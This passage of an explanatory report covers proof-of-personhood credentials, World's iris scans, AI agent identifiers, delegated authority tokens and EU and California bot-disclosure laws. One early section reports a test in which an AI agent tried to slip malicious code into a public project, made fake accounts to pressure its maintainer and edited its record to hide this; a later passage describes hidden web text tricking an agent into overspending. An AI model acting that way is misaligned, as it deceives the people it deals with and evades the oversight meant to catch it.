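If every rating requires a verified purchase, Ben can still copy the community's web of ratings, but he has to buy something for each one. A company that buys and rates its own products gets most of that money back, so verification protects better against attacks by rivals than against self-praise.

### A model that made its own accounts

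An AI agent can create fake accounts without a human operator suggesting it. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a July test in which it told AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

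The maintainer, who could read the proposed code instead of relying on the accounts' claims about it, refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which had used several names to feign support, responded to a public challenge by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. It also considered switching to a new identity, which would have let it drop a name with a bad record. One agent also left behind accounts that later agents found and used, so an account's history may not belong to whoever runs it now.

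Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but nobody had forbidden it either. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm, and it could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The incident shows that a model can deceive people without being told to, but not how often models would do so in ordinary use.

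## Proof of personhood: one credential per person

To deal with disposable accounts, Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary give each person one name that nobody can replace. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system could work now that AI can imitate people online. It proposes a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are people without showing who they are. The proposal assumes that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break the strongest cryptography. That cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so a working system would need a way to replace it if one of them became easy to solve.

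The issuer of a proof-of-personhood credential, such as a government, a charity or a company, must give each person at most one and take steps to limit theft and transfer. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at every service, so that nobody can use the credential to connect a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. This property is called unlinkability. It covers only the credential, so websites can still track people in other ways, for instance through their browsers.

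### From enrolment to use

Ana first gives an issuer evidence that she is a person, such as a tax number. Tobin South, one of the paper's authors, explains in MIT's *How to prove humanity online* that enrolment always has an offline component, either an appearance in person or an existing relationship with the government. The issuer checks that nobody has already used Ana's tax number to get a credential. Her phone then creates two linked numbers, a secret key that stays on the phone and a public key that goes on the issuer's list of valid keys. The issuer marks her tax number as used but does not record which public key she added.

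When Ana joins a forum, her phone sends a code that it calculates from her secret key and the forum's identity. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything else, that her secret key matches one of the public keys on the list and that the code comes from that secret key.

In a small example, which is not from the paper, the issuer's number is 5, the forum's is 7 and a dating site's is 11. To get a site's code, the phone raises the site's number to the power of the secret key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The public key comes from the issuer's number in the same way.

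| | Secret key | Public key | Code at the forum | Code at the dating site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 9 | 11 | 15 | 19 |

If Ana tries to register at the forum twice, her code is 4 both times, so the forum can refuse the second account. If the forum bans her, it keeps 4 on its blocklist. Her code at the dating site is 9, and the site's operators cannot tell that 4 and 9 belong to the same person. With numbers this small, anyone could try all 22 possible secret keys, but real systems have far too many to try. Adler and colleagues call such a code a nullifier. Designers of digital cash used the same idea to stop people from spending a coin twice.

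Ben could still make up a code, so the forum needs proof that he knows the secret key behind it. Suppose Ana is proving this for her code, 4. She picks a random number, say 3, and sends the remainder of 7³, which is 21. The forum replies with a random challenge, 4. Ana multiplies the challenge by her secret key, 6, and adds her random number to get 27. The remainders repeat every 22 powers, so she sends 27 − 22 = 5. The forum checks that 7⁵ and 21 × 4⁴ leave the same remainder, which is 17.

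Someone without the secret key could guess the challenge in advance and prepare an answer to it, but with billions of possible challenges they would rarely guess right. The forum learns nothing about Ana's key, because her random number masks it. The forum could have invented an equally convincing exchange by choosing the challenge and answer first and working out the opening number from them.

The full proof must also hide which public key is Ana's, and this takes more elaborate methods. She could then be anyone on the list, so a list of 50 people protects her much less than a list of 50 million.

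### What the cryptography can guarantee

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) turn such aims into formal security goals, including Sybil-resistance (one person cannot pass as many), authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. They define the goals with "ideal functionalities", imaginary intermediaries that do the job perfectly. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against such an intermediary. They also construct efficient protocols that meet the definitions.

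Their framework adds a second credential, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings. Ana could then show a site that she is one person and that others vouch for her. The framework still depends on the authority that issues the first credential, because if that authority enrols Ben twice by mistake, the mathematics protects both of his credentials equally.

### Three ways to check that a person is new

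An issuer can use government records, body measurements (biometrics) or other people's word to check whether someone has already enrolled. Adler and colleagues discuss the strengths and gaps of all three.

| Evidence | What it prevents | How people could still get two credentials | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | Enrolling again with the same document | Forged documents, or documents from two countries | About 850 million people without official identification, and anyone whose government withholds it |
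| Biometrics | Enrolling the same body twice | Tampered scanners | People far from a scanner, people whose features scan badly, and people who refuse |
| Social vouching | Enrolling people whom no trusted member knows | Separate circles of friends who each vouch | People with few connections |

Documents with a signed chip, such as modern passports, are harder to forge than a photograph of a card. The dissertation *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* includes a method for building anonymous credentials on existing government documents, so a government does not have to run the system itself.

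Biometrics reach the most people, but checking that each person enrolls only once gets harder as the system grows, because it must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With 17.9 million people enrolled, the chance of a false match between two people must be below about one in 1.8 billion to keep mistaken rejections below 1% of newcomers. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Error rates can also differ between demographic groups.

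Social vouching avoids central databases of biometrics or identity documents. Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood* describes a project that relies on personal trust relationships instead of biometrics. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes combining such relationships with credentials from companies, universities and communities. Each issuer confirms that the holder is unique among its own members, so someone who belongs to three of these organizations could have three credentials.

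Adler and colleagues accept more than one credential per person. A single issuer could shut someone out of every service that required a credential. With several issuers, people have a choice, and the number of credentials per person is still limited. A forum that accepts five issuers lets Ben cheat under five names instead of an unlimited number, but it cannot hold a fair vote unless it accepts only one issuer.

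### World and the Orb

World, formerly Worldcoin, has put a version of this idea into practice. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, conceived it with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, and a company called Tools for Humanity develops it. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom also worked at OpenAI. But it endorses no particular system and does not assess whether World meets the paper's two requirements.

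New users look into the Orb, a device that photographs their irises. The system turns the image into an iris code and compares it with the codes of people who have already enrolled. If none match, the user gets a World ID.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 17.9 million people had a World ID in April 2026, up from 10 million by January 2025. That is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a service that required a World ID would exclude nearly everyone. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), the app became widely available in October 2026, but "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. The app also handles other kinds of proof, and Axios reports that each company decides which level of verification to require, so two services that both accept World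 ID may be checking different things.

The partners that World announced in April include the dating app Tinder, which displays a badge on verified profiles in some countries, and Docusign, which plans to use World ID for document signing. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars will reserve some tickets for verified people on its 2027 tour.

World's check for Zoom video calls goes further than a personhood credential. It compares an image from the participant's visit to the Orb, a live selfie and the video that others on the call see. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that if all three match, a blue badge marks the participant as human and as the person they claim to be. This makes the credential hard to lend to someone else, but only because it is linked to a face. The check also ignores sound, so it would not detect a cloned voice.

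Tools for Humanity made the Zoom check generally available in October 2026, as part of a package for banks and other financial firms. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the partners helping to design it, but that World has not named any bank that already uses it.

World also has a financial interest in growth because it has its own cryptocurrency, WLD. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the investment firm Pantera Capital led the sale. Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users. In the project's defence, Orbs and staff cost money, and no government has built a comparable worldwide system.

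### Regulators and the right to be forgotten

World has its European headquarters in Bavaria, where the data-protection authority, BayLDA, began investigating it in spring 2023 because of the risks of using iris data (BayLDA, 2024). BayLDA (2025) ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase the iris codes it had collected from 24 July 2023 to 13 December 2024, if it still stored them to compare with those of new users. The foundation has one week to do this after the decision becomes definitive.

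In Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, replies that the decision concerns a process the project has abandoned. The system now encrypts each code and splits it into three pieces. In the simplest version of this, software might replace the number 7 with three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 41, −60 and 26, and store them in different places. None of the three reveals the 7 by itself, but the computers holding the pieces can work together to check whether a new code matches an old one.

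Splitting a code protects it against theft from a single database, but erasing someone's data still conflicts with limiting them to one credential. If World deletes everything about Ana, it can no longer recognise her on a second visit, so she can get a new credential and leave her old record behind. If it can still recognise her, it has kept something derived from her eyes. Any issuer faces this choice, including a government that crosses tax numbers off a list, though people can usually replace a leaked tax number but not their irises.

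Other regulators objected to paying people for scans. Brazil's regulator banned Tools for Humanity from offering compensation for biometric data, according to a January 2025 report listed in Biometric Update's *World*. On 23 September 2025, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered the company to stop its operations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity*. The commission cited a lack of transparency and invalid consent, according to BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*. It also considered the payments undue influence and iris scans more than proof of humanity requires, according to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*.

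Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025) reports that the company would ask the commission to reconsider. The company denied storing, selling or buying biometric data and warned that the order could deprive millions of Filipinos of protection against scams and AI-driven fraud. The commission's view that less intrusive evidence would be enough is plausible if the aim is only to show that someone is human. It is harder to defend if the aim is to enrol each person only once, because a selfie or a phone number cannot ensure that, and many people lack official documents.

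### What users say they want

For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people. They showed participants a short video explaining the credentials, discussed six uses with them, from banking to social media, and asked them to sketch a system they would trust.

Many participants preferred familiar checks because they knew what those checks revealed. One had heard of World ID and assumed it must keep some iris data to recognise her later. Others saw benefits, including a woman who earned money from online surveys and thought bots were taking her places, and a gamer who wanted to play against people.

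Participants trusted governments most as issuers, then nonprofit organisations. But one participant did not want a government credential for social media because she saw it as another layer of surveillance. For AI chatbots, participants' first choice of evidence was a phone number. A phone number is easy to give, but people can get several, so it does not limit them to one account. Participants' preferences therefore conflict with the purpose of the credential, at least for services they consider less sensitive.

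The study offers little evidence about exclusion. About two thirds of the participants had a graduate degree, and all lived in Europe, the United States or New Zealand. They also judged the credentials from a description, without using them.

### Selling, renting and stealing a credential

A credential shows that an issuer checked someone and found no earlier enrolment, but it does not show who is using the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of a person who verifies one dating profile and hands it to an AI agent to run a romance scam. The researchers behind the r/changemyview experiment could likewise have verified their own accounts and let software write the comments. A credential also does not show that its holder will cooperate. The trafficked scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, for example, could all have passed an iris scan.

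A personhood credential does limit the number of accounts per person. Adler and colleagues point to a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, which received nearly 18 million comments from bots. But the limit works only if people keep their credentials to themselves. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then pass them to machines. They cite a 2022 estimate that the existing market for fraudulent accounts is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

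The supply of rented credentials can come from anyone who holds one, including people who do not use the site. If a forum has 1,000 members in a country with a million credential holders, and one holder in a thousand rents out a credential for use there, machines can have as many verified accounts as the forum has members. Unlinkability makes this easier, because a holder can rent out the same credential for use on fifty sites without any of them finding out about the others, and a ban on one site does not carry over to the next.

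An imperfect limit can still deter cheating. The price of a rented credential works like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that honest newcomers do not pay it. The limit therefore works only where credentials are expensive compared with what a cheat can gain. Paying people to enrol may weaken the limit, since someone who enrolled only for the money has little reason to keep the credential.

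Issuers can make credentials expire or check periodically that the original holder still has them. Ide and Sharma's participants suggested face or fingerprint checks at login, partly because they expected people to share credentials with family and friends. These checks work better against thieves than against willing sellers, who can complete them themselves. Checking a face at every use, as on Zoom, would make renting credentials much more expensive but also burden honest users.

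Expiry can also undo a ban. If Ana gets a new secret key when she renews her credential, her codes change at every site, and a site that banned her no longer recognizes her. To prevent this, the issuer must link the new key to the old one, which means storing more information about her. Likewise, when someone loses a phone, an issuer that stores nothing cannot tell which key to cancel, and one that replaces keys too readily lets people get a second name.

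Theft does more harm when names are permanent. If a thief uses Ana's credential and gets her banned, she cannot start again, as someone banned from an ordinary account could. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that lasting bans could also hurt people who broke a rule by accident, and say that users must be able to learn the rules in advance.

### Trust in people with and without a credential

Permanent names can support cooperation without revealing who is a machine. In the earlier calculation, cooperation could withstand twice as large a share of machines that never help if their records followed them. A site can keep such records by tying each one to a credential's code. World's April upgrade introduced nullifiers that work only once, which makes users harder to track. A site cannot use a one-time code to recognize a returning cheat, so it has to keep records in some other way.

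A credential can also help people who are wrongly suspected of being AI. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his fluent speech and speaks on the phone through an AI version of his voice. Companies that filter out synthetic voices block him, and a credential would let him show that he is a real person.

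But when some people verify, the rest look more suspicious. Suppose a site has 800 people and 200 machines, and no machine gets a credential.

| Share of people who verify | Unverified people | Chance that an unverified account is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 20% |
| 50% | 400 | 33% |
| 75% | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 71% |
| 99% | 8 | 96% |

The last eight people have not changed their behavior, yet other users have good reason to treat them as machines. In the partner selection game, investing in a stranger became unprofitable once more than about 19% of candidates were machines that returned nothing. By that standard, verification makes trusting verified people worthwhile again, but makes trusting anyone else even less worthwhile.

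Economists call a related process unravelling. If everyone can freely disclose a fact, those with good news disclose it, and others take silence as a sign of bad news. Adler and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents that do not show that a real person is behind them. The inference often fails for people because many cannot get a credential or have reasons not to. A dissident may fear that the government will trace the credential, and a government could silence critics by denying them one. Adler and colleagues expect that others will discount what some people without credentials say, or even call it disinformation.

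They recommend having several issuers, offering other ways to access vital services, and using credentials to unlock extra features rather than basic access. They also argue that without credentials, sites overwhelmed by machines may demand identity documents, which could be worse because it would exclude many of the same people and expose everyone else's name. An estimated 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and some might find a personhood credential easier to get. Voluntary use does not prevent the shift shown in the table, however, because verification is already voluntary there.

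A human badge may also make deception more effective. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots drew more cooperation when they were labelled as human. A machine on a rented account would get that extra cooperation too, and its partners would have more reason to believe the label.

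## Identifiers for agents and laws that require disclosure

Many machines, such as agents that book flights or answer customers, do not need to pass as people. Their partners want to know which machine they are dealing with, how it has behaved and who is responsible for it. A personhood credential does not provide this information. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a separate identifier for AI systems. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

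### What the identifier refers to

The identifier refers to an instance, roughly one chat session with one user. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. The simplest version has two parts, one that all instances of a system share and one that belongs to a single instance.

An ID combines this identifier with a record. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system and its test results, a database of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The links matter because agents can divide up work. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID, so the police can follow the links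 back to the first agent and its user. This works only if the telephone company refuses callers without IDs, since the scammer could otherwise use agents that have none.

The company that runs the system for its users would issue the ID. Websites and other agents would see it when they deal with the instance, while some details, such as the user's name, might go only to the authorities. Encrypted connections prevent attackers from altering an ID in transit. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check, prevents attackers from inventing an ID in the company's name. A cryptographic link between the ID and each message prevents them from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent.

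These checks show who issued the record, but not whether it is accurate. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system's published description.

Independent certification could fill this gap, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a discouraging precedent. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and there is evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. When a certifier doesn't check applicants, the least trustworthy have the most reason to apply.

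The 2025 paper also discusses linking an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. This works like a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to other drivers.

### One purchase, from permission to payment

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could give an agent limited authority that others can check. The design extends OpenID Connect, the protocol that lets people use one account to log in to many websites.

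Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy her a return flight to Lisbon for at most €300. She could give the agent her card number, but then anyone who tricked the agent could spend her money. Under the proposed design, the purchase would go like this:

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email account. The provider signs a token, a small file that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which identifies it and can describe its abilities and limits.
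3. She tells the agent in ordinary words what it may do. Software turns her words into precise rules, such as "one flight, at most €300, before Friday", and she approves them.
4. She signs a third token, which contains the rules and a fingerprint of each of the other two. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in a file changes.
5. The agent finds a flight for €280 and sends the airline the tokens. The airline confirms that the provider recognises Ana and the agent, that Ana signed the third token, that the fingerprints match, that the permission has not expired and that €280 is within the limit. It then charges the card that Ana has stored there.

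If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into ordering a €2,000 ticket, the airline refuses the order because it checks the spending limit in the signed token instead of relying on the agent to respect it. A €290 ticket to the wrong city would pass the check unless the rules also named the destination. South and colleagues therefore rely mainly on precise rules about what an agent can access, and treat plain-language instructions as a supplement. Ana could also approve every unusual step herself, but people who get too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them.

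Unlike an airline, a forum may not need Ana's name. South and colleagues suggest combining their tokens with personhood credentials, so that a site meant for people can admit an agent if it acts for a real person. The site could then limit each person to one agent without learning who anyone is. The identity provider can still see which sites Ana's agent visits, which weakens her privacy. Credentials that Ana keeps herself and shows directly would avoid this, but they need more work before websites can use them as easily.

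### Standards and pilots in late 2026

Engineers cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, reports that standards groups mostly treat agents as running programs and not as users. SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs, gives each one a signed document that proves its name, which looks like a web address. AIMS, a draft standard, adds credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. The most common connections are between agents, which the A2A protocol covers, and between agents and their tools, which the MCP protocol covers.

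*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) resembles the proposal by South and colleagues. Its sample token, for an assistant that manages email, names the model, its version, the company that provides it, the instance and the user. The token lets the assistant read and draft email and view a calendar, and it expires after 24 hours.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, what to let them do, and how to keep records that nobody can later disown. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference announcement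 from Identiverse. The announcement describes the demonstration project as planned, but the NCCoE's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls it a potential project.

Most of this work helps businesses control what their own agents can access. It is less useful to someone on a forum who wonders whether a machine runs a stranger's account.

### What the European Union requires

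Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure but not an identifier. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but, as the law firm Cobalt (2026) points out, left the start date of Article 50 at 2 August. The only delay to Article 50 was for generative systems already on the market by that date, which had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes this delay to the amendment.

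All four duties in the article therefore apply now. Two bind providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into service under their own name. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, and they must mark generated content. The other two duties bind those who use AI systems professionally. These users must tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some published texts.

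The first duty, the one that concerns hidden machines, also binds providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that make bookings, negotiate or write to people. According to the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider cannot know in advance whether an agent will meet people, it must design the agent to disclose itself wherever that is reasonably likely. The article itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI, and the guidelines are not binding, so courts may not enforce the requirement to say whom the agent acts for.

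According to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, neither a notice in the terms of use nor the statement "I am a digital assistant" is enough disclosure. If a user asks whether the system is an AI, it must say so. An agent given the instructions from the scam study by Gressel and colleagues would break this rule if it were sold in the EU.

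There are several exceptions:

- Providers need not disclose what is obvious to a reasonably observant person. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the guidelines interpret this narrowly, because knowing that chatbots exist does not mean recognising one.
- Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime can stay hidden, unless the public uses them to report crimes.
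- Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, so experiments like the one by Yan and colleagues remain possible.
- A person who properly reviews AI-written messages and sends them as their own need not mention the AI. Scam workers who polish their messages with ChatGPT therefore fall outside this duty, though not outside the laws against fraud.

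The Act's disclosure duty applies to free, open-source systems, but not to those who publish only components, such as a model that others build into a system. Someone who assembles such parts into a bot may become its provider and take on the duty, but the authorities would have to find that person to enforce it. The Act does not require websites that only host what others post to look for hidden machines, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve labels and help people detect AI content.

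National authorities do most of the enforcing, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### What California requires

California's law is narrower and binds the person who uses the bot. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so promote a sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law covers accounts whose actions are all or nearly all automated and exempts companies that run online platforms.

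A prosecutor therefore has to prove intent as well as concealment. A hidden bot that only befriends people, argues about ethics or joins a group task does not break this law. Fake reviews come closer to breaking it, since they promote sales.

A 2025 California bill would have required nearly all bots that people could mistake for humans to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. *AB 410*, an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed adding civil penalties and explicitly empowering the attorney general and local prosecutors to enforce the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that a rule for all bots, including harmless ones, violates freedom of speech. The committee found this debatable because the bill let bots discuss anything once they had identified themselves.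 The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

### The machines that stay unlabelled

The people most willing to obey disclosure laws are those whose machines do the least harm. If 300 of a site's 1,000 accounts are machines and 80% of those are labelled, 60 machines remain unlabelled. Together with the 700 people, they make up 760 unlabelled accounts, of which about 8% are machines.

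| Share of machines with a label | Hidden machines | Chance that an unlabelled account is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30% |
| 50% | 150 | 18% |
| 80% | 60 | 8% |
| 95% | 15 | 2% |

Labels help a great deal here, even though many machines lack them. If 8% of unlabelled strangers were machines, trusting them would still be profitable in the partner selection game, where the limit was a machine share of about 19% even if every hidden machine returned nothing.

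The hidden machines are not a random sample, though. Suppose that 40 of the 300 machines exist to cheat people and that none of these has a label. These 40 are 13% of all machines but two thirds of the hidden ones. They also make up 5.3% of unlabelled accounts, compared with 4% of all accounts before labelling. An unlabelled account is therefore much less likely to be a machine than any account was before labelling, but slightly more likely to be a cheat.

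People cannot pick out the remaining machines by eye. If they were as accurate as the participants in the experiment with hidden teammates, 10 out of 11 of their suspicions would be wrong. An operator with good software could also easily open about 104 more unlabelled accounts, which would raise the share of hidden machines past 19%.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concedes that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots. It argues that labels on other bots would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Labels could also make people less careful, since those who see many labels may take a missing one as a sign that an account is human. None of the experiments with labels tested this.

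Honest operators also have a reason to hide that their agents are machines. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, labeling a bot as a machine lowered cooperation with it by about ten percentage points. A site can offset this by giving identified machines benefits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests separate channels in which agents work faster and under looser limits, and Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services slow down machines without an ID but still admit them.

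But a site that cannot tell hidden machines from people has to slow down everyone without an ID, including the 700 people. If people can avoid the limits by showing a personhood credential, the limits affect hidden machines and people who cannot or will not get a credential. Someone hiding a machine would then need to rent credentials, which costs more than leaving off a label.

### Where a record should attach

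An agent's reputation can belong to the instance, the developer's system or the user behind it. Each choice gives a different result when someone copies or updates the agent.

A record attached only to an instance is as easy to discard as the pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick studied, because opening a new chat creates a new instance. An operator with 50 copies could cheat 50 partners, each of whom would see a clean record. If all the copies shared the operator's record, the second partner could see that the first had been cheated.

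Links between IDs solve part of this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session keep its ID when the user reloads it. If a user continues a conversation in two directions, each branch would get a new ID that links back to the original. But a user can avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session, and detecting this would require inspecting what people write.

A record attached to the developer's system survives such tricks. It suits faults that all copies share, such as being easy to hijack, but not misconduct that users order. One fraudster would damage the standing of everyone who uses the same model, and a careful user would share the credit for good conduct with thousands of others, as the human candidates did in the partner selection game.

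The user is the hardest of the three to replace, if the identity provider or credential issuer gives each person only one identity. Users also usually choose the agent's purpose and keep what it earns. A record of cheating is therefore best attached to the user, although the user would then be blamed for harm done by an agent that an outsider had hijacked. Chan and colleagues warn that sites could use IDs to track people, as they do with cookies, and that ranking users could unfairly shut some of them out.

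It is also unclear whether an updated agent should count as the same agent. If it counts as new, its owner can drop a bad record by changing a line of code. If it counts as the same, the owner can earn trust with a careful version and then replace it with one that cheats. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating a program's code as its identity, with a cryptographic proof of which code ran and which operator it belongs to. This stops anyone from secretly swapping the program, but it also means that every security fix changes the agent's identity.

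Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise for retrained systems, in which each gets a new identifier linked to its old one. Partners could then count old complaints in full and give old praise less weight until the new version had earned its own. Honest owners would still lose some standing with every update, which gives them a reason to delay fixing flaws.

### What each mark tells a stranger

| | Personhood credential | Agent identifier | Plain label |
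|---|---|---|---|
| What a stranger learns | An issuer enrolled a person, who has a limited number of accounts here | Which system and instance this is, and sometimes who answers for it | This account is a machine |
| What stays unknown | Whether a machine now runs the account | Whether the record is accurate and the agent will behave well | Whose machine it is and how it has behaved elsewhere |
| Whom the stranger must trust | The issuer | The company that issued the ID, and any certifier | The operator |
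| Why someone might misuse it | To pass a machine off as a person | To borrow another agent's good record | Little reason |

A plain label identifying an agent as a machine is the simplest mark and the easiest to believe, because an operator who admits to running a machine usually loses cooperation. The lack of a label is much weaker evidence that a partner is human, since anyone can leave it off. A personhood credential is worth faking, because people cooperate more with partners they take for human, and someone without one may just be a person who lacks the right documents.

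An agent identifier is most informative when a machine behaves badly, because the victim can use it to report the machine and may be able to find its owner. A label that only marks the partner as a machine doesn't help the victim do this, unless the operator follows the EU's guidelines and names the person behind the machine.

The marks can also be combined. If Ana's agent shows an identifier tied to her personhood credential, a forum's moderators can tell that it is a machine, that one person is responsible for it, and that banning her would also ban any copies she makes of it.
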